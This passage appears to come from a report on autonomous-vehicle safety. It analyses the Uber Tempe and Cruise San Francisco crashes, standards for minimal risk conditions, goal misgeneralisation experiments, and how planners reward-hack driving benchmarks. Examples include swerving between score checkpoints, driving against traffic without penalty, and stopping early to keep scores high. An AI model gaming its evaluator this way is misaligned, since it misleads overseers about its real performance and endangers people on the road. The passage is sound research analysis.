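Uber told the NTSB that it was worried, sensibly, about false alarms making the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't say whether any of these followed needless braking. But a low number of needless hard stops is a poor proxy for safety, because a car that never brakes hard, even in an emergency, also makes none.

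The one-second delay made sense only if the operator was watching the road, because no alert sounded when it began and she had to notice the danger herself. Uber had reason to doubt that operators would always be watching. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, and in the autumn of 2017 it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

Uber also designed the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, as if only preventing a crash mattered. A pedestrian is more likely to survive a slower impact, so this design would have been wrong even with a perfectly attentive operator.

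By a rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. Without the delay, but within Uber's other limits and assuming no lag in the brakes, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because the jerk limit made the braking build up slowly. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. A better measure would have had no delay and a much higher jerk limit, and would have let the car brake hard even when it was too late to avoid the crash.

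The Volvo came with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from both. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman moved, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

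### What caused the Tempe crash

Perception and prediction errors created the emergency. Uber replayed the crash in simulation using software from September 2018. This software kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and it accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. In the simulation, it recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than four seconds before it and avoided the crash.

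In the last 1.2 seconds, though, the safety measure was at fault. The software still classified the woman as a bicycle, but it had correctly predicted the collision and held off braking anyway. The car could have waited a second before braking even if it had correctly recognised a person stepping out from behind a parked truck.

After the crash, Uber phased out the delay and let the system brake hard to make a collision less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph. That result doesn't show how often the car would have braked needlessly at the old speed.

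The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. She had been streaming a video throughout the trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

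The Board found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads riskier, though it did not name the braking design in the probable cause. It accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in a system still in development, but only if other safeguards are in place during the delay.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had no operator in its car. At about 9:29 p.m. the car and a Nissan set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, throwing her into the Cruise car's lane, and then fled.

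Most of the details come from a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the report, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote its technical annex. Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, as Smith (2024) points out, and the published annex has long redactions. The times below are measured from when the Cruise car hit the woman.

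- **−2.9 seconds:** The Nissan hits her.
- **−0.78 seconds:** She lands in the Cruise car's lane.
- **−0.25 seconds:** The Cruise car sends its first braking and steering commands, at 19.1 mph.
- **0 seconds:** It hits her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel runs over her 0.23 seconds later.
- **1.78 seconds:** It stops with her underneath.
- **1.83 seconds:** It starts moving again to pull over.
- **5.8 seconds:** A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a stop.
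- **8.8 seconds:** It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent calculates that the car could have avoided the first impact only by starting to brake as soon as the woman landed in its lane, and judges that a reasonable human driver probably would have hit her too. But Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car had earlier warning. At 4.8 seconds before the car hit her, its forecasts for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not consider that two other road users might collide. Exponent and Koopman agree that an alert human driver would have stayed put and investigated instead of pulling over.

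### Why the car moved again

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the manoeuvre after a collision was meant to minimise safety risks and "other disruption". In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was, depending on who or what was involved, which part of the car had been hit and how severe the collision seemed.

After a frontal collision with the woman, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. But the software recorded a side collision, which it ranked as less severe, so the car looked for a place to stop at the edge of the road. The software located an impact based on where it had been tracking the object just beforehand. The lidar sensors it used for this could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the resulting track put her beside the car instead of in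 front of it.

A mapping error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, which satisfied the location requirement for the manoeuvre. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on. If either the map or the detected impact location had been right, the car would probably have stayed put.

The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet. The car stopped because the woman's body was resisting its motion, which made a wheel spin and eventually triggered a check for mechanical faults. The software never identified that someone was underneath. The left-side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

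### What was wrong with the pull-over rule

Exponent says the root cause of the car's movement was that its software mistook the impact for a side collision. This was a perception failure under the usual test, because the same rule would have kept the car still if the software had located the woman correctly.

But the rule was also unsafe given what the software had recorded. When choosing how to respond to a collision, Cruise's system treated anything other than a vehicle or other large object as a possible pedestrian, so Exponent concludes that the software's failure to classify the woman consistently made no difference to the pull-over. The car drove on after recording that its side had hit something that might be a person. Somebody hit by the side of a car can also end up against a wheel, so it would not have been safe to move even if the collision had been on the side, as the software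 recorded.

The rule depended on the software locating the person correctly, which is least reliable just after an impact, when the person may be too close for the sensors to detect. The rule also made no use of the car's recent history. Koopman points out that the car had tracked a pedestrian, then lost track of her after another vehicle hit her a few feet away. He argues that it should have needed at least approval from remote staff before moving. Those staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Waiting for them would have added only about three seconds to its time in the lane.

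A better rule would keep the car still after contact with anything that might be a person, until its sensors or a human had confirmed that nobody was touching the car or under it. The rule would need an exception for greater dangers, such as a fire. On a city street with a 25 mph limit, the extra wait would usually do little harm.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems and updated the part of the software that detects collisions. The company says that with the update, the car would have stayed still in this crash. It does not explain whether it improved how the software locates impacts, changed the rule for pulling over, or both. Only a change to the rule would protect a person whose location the software still got wrong.

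Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, reportedly called the crash an "edge case" at a meeting the next day. Cruise later estimated that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but a fleet with the same fault driving about two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would have such a collision about once every 5 to 50 weeks.

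### Stopping can be dangerous too

A simpler rule would make the car stop immediately whenever anything goes wrong and never move again without help. This would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, but it would cause other crashes. In August 2024 Cruise recalled 1,194 systems because they could brake unexpectedly, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). Some did so when a vehicle was following closely, and Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* lists the danger as a rear-end collision. Uber had built its one-second delay to prevent this kind of needless braking.

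A car that has stopped safely can also endanger people by staying where it is. San Francisco residents and officials had complained about stranded Cruise cars since the service began in 2022 and said the cars got in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Smart Cities Dive. A car stopped in front of a fire station, for example, may delay an ambulance heading to an unrelated emergency.

Cruise tried to balance these risks in its rules for malfunctions, which Exponent reproduces. A car with degraded performance should pull over somewhere safe. If it has lost part of its main driving system, it should slow gradually while steering out of high-risk areas such as intersections. If it has lost all of that system, it should stop quickly in its lane. The more of its abilities a car still has, the further these rules let it drive before stopping. The pull-over after a collision needed a similar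 limit, based on the software's confidence that the space around and under the car was clear.

### From "minimal" to "mitigated" risk

Cruise designed the pull-over to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, or stable stopped state. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest possible under J3016, the terminology standard of the engineering association SAE. J3016 also states that safety is outside its scope. A car could therefore meet the definition even if it dragged someone for 20 feet before parking at the kerb.

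Standards bodies have gradually made the definition of a minimal risk condition more modest. In January 2020, *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from Britain's national standards body, BSI, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June, the definition had become a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Neither version covers harm to someone the car has already hit.

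Stanford CIS (2022), from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, proposed splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the state a particular car can reach given the limits of its own driving system. The *expected* condition is the state it should reach given the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, ignoring those limits. If a car stops in a fast lane because its software can't find an empty hard shoulder, it has reached the attainable condition but not the expected one. J3016's definition corresponded to the attainable condition, so a poor driving system could meet it by doing the little it was capable of.

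A standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) classifies the manoeuvres that bring an automated car to a minimal risk condition, from a straight stop or a stop within the lane to a stop on the shoulder, and sets out principles for choosing among them. It includes test procedures for only the two simplest, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. It also doesn't cover how a car detects that a manoeuvre is needed, and Cruise's failure began with the detection of the collision.

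In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully driverless systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One is UN Regulation No. 185. Under the treaty procedure quoted by the United Nations (2026), countries that object to a regulation do not have to apply it.

By then, the drafters had adopted a term that no longer implied the car had found the safest possible state. A May 2026 amendment, listed on the vehicle regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a *mitigated* risk condition".

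The rules still leave the hardest choice to the manufacturer. They set out when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how it gets there or where it ends up, according to a proposed text for the official guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under that text, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. Flexibility about how and where to stop is reasonable, since the right place depends on the road, but a manufacturer could still write a pull-over rule like Cruise's and would have to find the flaw through its own safety work.

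Regulators may also have trouble learning about bad stops. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on what manufacturers must report as a failure to reach the minimal risk condition, notes that the regulation does not require a report when a car reaches that condition in an unsafe place, and does not define "unsafe". The regulation also does not require a report when a conflict arises during the process. These gaps concern only one category of report, and an injury might still trigger another.

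The drafters also postponed some questions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a recommendation to drop an explanation of how fallbacks would differ between two classes of driverless vehicle, because the expert group had not fully explored this. The group has asked to continue with a second phase, in which GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two rounds of amendments.

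## When the system learns a different goal from the one it was set

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward function is correct. Training adjusts the system's policy using the score as its only information about what the designers want. If two goals would earn the same score in every training situation, the score can't determine which one the system learns. Nobody finds out which it learned until it meets a situation where the two goals require different actions.

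Suppose engineers train a car in a simulator with a reward that correctly penalises passing a school bus while its red lights are flashing. Every simulated bus that flashes its lights also swings out its stop arm, so a policy that waits for flashing lights and a policy that waits for stop arms earn the same score on every drive. Which policy the car learns depends partly on which cue its network picks up more easily and partly on chance, such as the network's random starting values. If the car learned to wait for stop arms, it will drive past a bus that is flashing its lights but whose arm has jammed.

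This is goal misgeneralisation. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, write the condition compactly. Let $\pi^{R}$ be the best policy for the intended reward $R$, and $\pi^{R'}$ the best policy for some other reward $R'$. The learned policy $\pi$ has misgeneralised if

$$\text{in training: } \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R}, \qquad \text{in new situations: } \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R}.$$

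Engineers can distinguish this fault from a faulty reward function, like the points in the boat race, by running the reward function used in training over a recording of the failure. If the bad behaviour earns a high score, the reward function is probably faulty. A low score suggests that the policy learned a different goal, unless the system had stopped functioning sensibly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur in one system.

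### The coin that moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points, so the reward matches the goal exactly. The agents trained on 100,000 different levels, so they could not succeed by memorising a route, but in every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

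The experimenters then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still cleared the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A baseline that only moved right, jumped right and dropped right at random collected it in 55.50 percent, because the coin often lies on the way. The extra 3.63 points may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent jumps against the right-hand wall endlessly while the coin lies visible behind it. Langosco and colleagues, using a different baseline, found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent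 blind to coins would, so the coin may have influenced their behavior somewhat.

They also varied the share of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. When just 2 percent of levels had one, the agents went for the coin much more often, and larger shares helped more.

Ordinary training maximises the average reward, which is why such a small share can matter and a much smaller one may not. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points, and an agent that only runs right misses it in half the levels where the coin has moved. If these levels make up a share $s$ of training, the agent loses $10 \times 0.5 \times s = 5s$ points per level on average. At 2 percent, the loss is 0.1 points, which can be enough to change what the agent learns. At one level in 100,000, it is 0.00005 points, which would be too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs. Edge cases in driving are far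 rarer than 2 percent, or one trip in fifty.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation remains possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the worst expected *regret*. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy earns in a situation and the best it could have earned there. In grid-world experiments, training methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary randomised training, though they didn't always find the policies that the theorem describes. These methods also need a simulator that can produce the situations where the learned goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour.

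A system can learn the wrong goal even when that goal only roughly matches the intended one during training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and ignored the cheese when it was elsewhere. When the cheese's position varied within a small region around the corner during training, going to the corner no longer always worked, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

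Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found a similar problem in a game where an agent earns points for apples and loses points when monsters catch it. Shields protect the agent but earn no points. The agent trained on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, even though it had earned points for apples throughout training and never for a shield. Training on games of 100 steps fixed the problem.

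In the coin game, a person can resolve the ambiguity between goals with one answer. Armstrong and colleagues built an agent that uses unrewarded footage from the new levels to produce two candidate goals, roughly "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". A person then picks the correct one from two pictures. After further training on that choice, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. The algorithm is proprietary to a company where two of the researchers work, and they tested it only on this game, which has far fewer candidate goals than a driving scene.

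### Is a competent mistake worse than a clumsy one?

Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation "might be more dangerous" than a loss of competence. They argue that an agent which keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad situations, while an incompetent one only has accidents.

An experiment by Shah and colleagues supports this. An agent in a simulated landscape has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, gaining points for each correct visit and losing points for each wrong one. During training, a bot that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. The experimenters then substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed that bot too, skilfully avoiding obstacles but continuing to lose points, even though its past rewards were part of its input. It scored far below a policy that moved at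 random. When the experimenters instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which usually leaves the score near zero in this game.

But a stuck agent is harmless there because the designers built a world in which doing nothing has no consequences. On a real street, a car that fails to brake at 40 mph can kill someone just as a car that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can. Uber's car in Tempe killed a pedestrian without a misgeneralised goal. So competent pursuit of a wrong goal isn't worse than a malfunction in every case. The claim is more convincing about how far the harm can go, because a broken system tends to stop at the first obstacle, while a competent one steers around it and carries on. Its behaviour may also look normal until the goals diverge. This difference matters more for a system with a wide choice of actions than for a car, whose worst outcomes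 are mostly collisions either way.

### Cars that copy the wrong cue

Cars trained by imitation have a closely related problem. Their stated objective is to do what the human driver did, but several rules can match the recordings equally well.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from video in which the dashboard is visible. In the recordings, an indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until somebody brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If engineers cover the dashboard in the training video, the same network learns to respond to the pedestrian. This error is called *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what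 caused it.

A car's own speed can mislead a planner in the same way. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, and the recording has ten frames per second. In 299 of the 300 frames, the driver's next action is to stay put. A policy that never accelerates from a standstill therefore matches the human 99.7 percent of the time without using the light. On the road, with no human to end the wait, the policy stays stopped even after the light turns green, because a speed of zero is its cue to stay and staying keeps the speed at zero. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, observed excessive stopping and difficulty in starting again in a simulator, and called this the *inertia problem*.

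The same shortcut can make a planner keep driving when it should brake, because it has learned from recordings in which a car travelling at a steady speed usually keeps that speed. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) show a research planner called VAD plotting a course into a stopped vehicle. They think VAD was probably relying on the car's forward motion, though a single picture can't rule out that it failed to detect the vehicle.

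De Haan and colleagues reproduced an earlier experiment by Wang and others in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two otherwise identical networks learned to drive from overhead images, and one also received the car's recent positions.

| | Without past positions | With past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out human driving (perplexity) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Interventions needed | 1.30 | 2.94 |
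| Collisions | 3.38 | 6.49 |

The network with more information predicted the human driver better but drove about half as well. The exact ratio means little because the collision figures vary a lot (6.49 has a spread of ±5.72). Developers should worry that the network that drove worse had the lower error on recorded driving, which is the number that training minimises.

Collecting more recordings doesn't necessarily help. Most real driving consists of a few simple behaviours, and Codevilla and colleagues found that performance can fall as the data grows, because the additional hours mostly repeat them.

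### Planners in 2025 and 2026

Recent planners still appear to have this weakness. When Tang and colleagues fed the planner VAD a false speed of zero, the share of simulated routes it completed successfully fell from 16.91 to 3.45 percent. Their own planner, which they designed to keep information about the car's motion separate from its perception of the scene, fell from 19.23 to 5.82 percent. These results are suggestive but not a clean test of the inertia problem, because a planner that used speed properly would also plan badly from a false reading. The experiment also didn't measure whether cars failed to set off.

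*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites work by Li and others in which removing the planners' view of the road barely changed their scores on a standard set of recorded drives. According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), newer benchmarks try to prevent this. One of them, NAVSIM, drops the scenes that a car could handle just by holding its speed.

The training method also matters. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports that adding the car's own state as an input lowered an imitation-trained planner's score on the nuPlan benchmark from 61.25 to 54.76, but raised the score of a planner trained by reinforcement learning from 78.79 to 90.38. This is probably because a planner that learns by driving is trained on the results of its own choices. If it sits at a green light, it makes no progress and training corrects it, whereas a planner that only copies recordings gets no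 such correction.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) calls the whole family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". It also mentions researchers who reject causal confusion as the diagnosis and blame the gap between the recorded situations and those that the policy's own errors create. The two explanations are hard to separate in the case of the stopped car, because that failure requires both a bad cue and a policy whose actions keep producing that cue.

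### Does the policy have a goal at all?

The main objection to this account is that the word "goal" may overstate what these systems learn. The coin agent might have learned only to press right and jump if something is in the way. A car that sits at a green light hardly seems to be pursuing anything. Describing either as having the wrong goal may lead people to expect planning and persistence that the policy doesn't have.

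Shah and colleagues reply with a definition that refers only to behaviour, so a policy doesn't have to represent a goal internally or "desire" it. A policy's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but behaves consistently with some other goal instead. The coin agent fits this definition, but the car at the green light probably doesn't, because Shah and colleagues also look for a non-trivial task that the policy does almost perfectly, and standing still is nearly trivial. Causal confusion can therefore produce goal misgeneralisation, but it often produces a cruder failure.

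Langosco and colleagues calculate whether a path through a grid is better explained by a mixture of *agents*, each heading for some square, or a mixture of *devices*, each following a fixed rule about what to do when facing a wall, an empty square or the goal. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, the probability of an agent was 0.9999. For paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route, it was 0.07. The experimenters generated these paths with a script, so the test shows that the measure can separate clear cases, but not whether a trained network is better described as an agent or a device. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. The result also depends on which devices are included, since a device that could see slightly more could follow the rule "keep going right".

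The behavioural definition is good enough for classifying a failure after it happens. It is less useful for predicting the next one, because the two descriptions lead to different predictions. If the coin agent has the goal of reaching the end of the level, it should go left when that is the only way round, but if it has a habit of pressing right, it should get stuck.

One result from the coin game suggests that the agent had learned a habit of moving right rather than a goal of reaching the end wall. The *critic*, a second learned component used in training, estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimate peaked just before the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall would have stopped or come back. The result is also consistent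 with a goal of getting as far right as possible.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) present evidence for something more goal-like. They trained 108 agents to find particular objects in mazes, such as a red cross, then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a single score and used the scores to predict the agent's choices between pairs not used to calculate the scores. The predictions were right for 89.73 percent of these pairs, compared with about half for guessing. Training did not require the agents to have such a consistent ranking. Preferences from a first round of training also survived a second round with a different target. However, shape influenced the choices more than colour did, and a policy that reacts strongly to crosses and weakly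 to rings would produce a consistent ranking without pursuing a goal.

A more decisive experiment would put the preferred object behind a long detour, or move it midway, and check whether the agent changes its route to reach it. The evidence would be stronger still if researchers found the part of the network that encodes the target, altered it, and saw the agent head somewhere else. For a car stuck at a junction, engineers can settle the question more easily in a simulator. They can turn the light green while the speed reading stays at zero, then keep the light red and feed in a small false speed. If the car ignores the green light but pulls away on the false speed, it has learned the shortcut.

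## Exploiting the scoring rule or the test environment

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when every training score is right, but a system can also learn the faults of whatever produces its score. This evaluator may be a formula, a simulator, a set of software tests or another learned model. All these evaluators have blind spots, meaning differences in behaviour that do not affect the score. If a policy's behaviour gets worse in a blind spot while something the evaluator measures gets better, the score rises and training keeps the change. On a real road, a driving policy trained this way may endanger a cyclist riding in a part of its path that the evaluator never checked.

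### Two checks in five seconds

The *rater feedback score* comes from *WOD-E2E* (2025), a collection of rare driving scenes that Waymo published for testing end-to-end planners. At a critical moment in each scene, human raters choose three possible paths for the next five seconds and rate each from 0 to 10, starting at 10 and subtracting two points for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. At least one of the three paths must be acceptable.

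A planner then proposes its own path, and its score depends on how close that path comes to the rated ones at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, the rule allows an error of 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. A planner within these limits gets the full rating, $s$, of the path it matched. Outside them it gets

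$$s \times 0.1^{\,e-1},$$

where $e$ is the error divided by the allowance, in whichever direction is worse. An error of twice the allowance therefore leaves a tenth of the rating. At each of the two moments, the planner keeps the best of its three results. The final score is the average for the two moments, or 4 if the average is lower.

Suppose raters gave a 9 to driving straight on. A planner proposes a path that is 1 metre to the left of the rated path after one second, 2 metres after two and 0.9 metres after three, and that rejoins it by the fourth. At two seconds, a car of ordinary width is more than half in the next lane. The path still scores 9 at both checks and 9 overall, the same as driving straight on.

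Taking the best match at each time can also reward a path that hits an obstacle. Suppose raters gave 9 to passing the obstacle on the left and 8 to passing it on the right. A path that is on the left at 3 seconds and on the right at 5 seconds scores 8.5, even if it goes through the obstacle in between.

In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) identify two routes to reward hacking, one through the gap between checks and the other through the best-match rule. They worry that the best-match rule lets a planner learn whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy in each scene. Their training method, DIAL, uses a modified score with a separate fix for each route.

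One fix is to check the path every second. If the allowance is also 1 metre at one and two seconds, the swerving path scores only 0.9 at the two-second check, and its average over five checks falls from 9 to about 7.4. More frequent checks also limit how far the car can swerve between them. At the limit of tyre grip, roughly 8 m/s², a car can swing out about 2 metres and back in two seconds, but only half a metre in one second.

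The other repair replaces the best match with a weighted sum over all the rated paths. A path with rating $y$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\tau y}$, where a larger $\tau$ gives high ratings more of the weight. With ratings of 9, 8 and 3 and DIAL's setting of $\tau = 0.3$, the weights are 0.52, 0.39 and 0.09. A planner that matches only the best path scores about 4.7, and one that matches only the second-best scores 3.1. The old rule would have given them 9 and 8, so a planner had little incentive to match the better path if the other was easier to copy. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the planner can't change them by moving closer to one path.

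Lu and colleagues trained planners on several versions of the score and evaluated them all on Waymo's original. Training on the original gave a score of 7.990 on scenes not used in training. Checking every second gave 7.965, using the weighted sum gave 8.147, and making both changes gave 8.211. Unsurprisingly, the extra checks alone didn't help by this measure, because Waymo's score can't reward better driving between its two checks. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the planners swerved less. The paper identifies ways to game the score but does not document a dangerous manoeuvre on the road.

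### Familiar scenes and new ones

Lu and colleagues split 438 rated scenes into 338 for training and 100 held out for evaluation. They also trained four existing planners on the score. One of them, Curious-VLA, rose from 5.827 to 7.157 on the full set, which includes the training scenes, but gained only 0.146 on the held-out scenes. If every scene counts equally, it gained an average of about 1.7 points on the training scenes, more than eleven times as much as on the held-out ones. DIAL's planner generalised better but still gained about three times as much on the training scenes (1.5 points) as on the held-out ones (0.5).

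A planner can get such a gain by learning where the highly rated paths lie in 338 particular scenes, which helps little in new scenes. In one variant of DIAL, the score on the training scenes kept rising, reaching 8.156, while the score on held-out scenes fell. Lu and colleagues call this the standard signature of reward hacking, though ordinary memorisation would produce the same curves.

Held-out scenes can expose memorisation but not a fault in the scoring rule, because the same rule is used to score them. A planner that swerved after two seconds in every scene would score equally well on the training scenes and the held-out ones. To catch it, someone has to measure the swerving separately.

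### Driving the wrong way for free

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports such separate measurements on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives. NAVSIM's original score resembles the Mosaic planner's formula but gives the direction of travel a weight of zero. The paper compares 42 pairs of paths that were nearly identical on everything the score covers, but one path in each pair went an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic. The average difference in score was 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

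Zhu and colleagues then looked at planners that other developers had trained by imitation and then trained further with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning version of a planner called DiffusionDrive scored 0.029 higher than its imitation version. They rescored the same paths with an extended score that NAVSIM's designers published later, which adds direction of travel, lane keeping and more measures of comfort. The advantage shrank to 0.003, too little to distinguish from zero. Most of the apparent improvement was specific to the narrower set of driving qualities that the original score measured.

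In another planner, ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning raised the original score from 0.863 to 0.905, while compliance with the direction of travel fell from 0.993 to 0.982. A third planner, NoRD, improved on both measures. So training doesn't always worsen unscored behaviour, but nothing in the score prevents it from doing so.

Adding the missing term helps with that particular behaviour. TOAD, a system that searches for a high-scoring path while it drives, found paths that complied less with the direction of travel when it optimised the original score. Its average compliance rose slightly when the objective included direction.

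### A controller that hides bad plans

NAVSIM can also miss jerkiness in a planned path, and adding a new term to the score may not fix this. A simulated controller steers a simulated car along the path, and NAVSIM scores where the car goes, not the plan itself. The controller can't follow every wobble, so a jerky plan can produce a smooth drive. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive's plans, they removed 70 to 74 percent of the wobble in heading, but the average score changed by less than 0.01.

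This matters if the real car follows its plans differently. Zhu and colleagues tested planners in 288 difficult simulated scenes where the car made a new plan every half second. In one version, a controller followed each plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator simply put the car where the plan said it would be. For a planner called Qwen-Drive, reinforcement learning reduced the number of times the car left the road in one version and more than quadrupled it in the other:

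| How the simulator moved the car | Road departures before reinforcement learning | Road departures after |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | 66 | 27 |
| Playback | 26 | 111 |

Records from an earlier playback test show that the car got into trouble because it could keep planning to slow down without doing so. About 83 percent of its plans included slowing down, but the car carried out only the first half second of each plan, and the next plan usually set a higher speed for the same moment. In 196 scenes, all seven new plans raised the speed in this way, compared with one scene before reinforcement learning.

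Both sizes of ReCogDrive also improved with the controller and got worse under playback, while NoRD and TOAD improved under both. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the controller may have hidden faults that playback exposed, but they haven't isolated the cause. Playback is also less realistic in one respect, since no real car follows a plan exactly. The result still weakens the score as evidence of safe driving, because whether some planners improved or got worse depended on a part of the simulator outside the planner.

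### Scores that favour doing less

Some driving benchmarks can reward a car for stopping early. Version 2.0 of the CARLA simulator's leaderboard multiplied the percentage of the route a car completed by a factor below 1 for every infraction. *SimLingo* (2025) points out that on a long route, a car could score more by stopping early than by finishing.

Suppose a car on a ten-kilometre route commits one infraction per kilometre, and each infraction multiplies its score by 0.7. The car scores $30 \times 0.7^3 \approx 10.3$ if it stops after three kilometres, but only $100 \times 0.7^{10} \approx 2.8$ if it finishes. A better driver would have less reason to stop, but *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that the best systems on this leaderboard scored only 6.8 out of 100. Version 2.1 changed the penalty to reward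 finishing the route.

Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, has a comfort measure with a similar fault. It is the share of moments when acceleration, turning and jerk stay within set limits, and a car that barely moves stays within all of them. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared twenty published systems and found that those that drove better tended to have lower comfort scores, with a correlation of −0.73. The system with the highest comfort score, 51.51, had a driving score of only 30.47, while the systems that drove best had comfort scores around 20.

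The comfort limits came from ordinary human driving, but Bench2Drive consists of edge cases where the right response is often to brake hard or swerve. A car that avoids a child by braking hard therefore loses comfort points. The comparison doesn't show that anyone trained a system to exploit this, and the paper addressed the problem by leaving comfort out of its main results. But a developer who added this measure to a reward would give the car an incentive to hesitate when it needs to brake hard or swerve.

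### Faults in simulators and learned scorers

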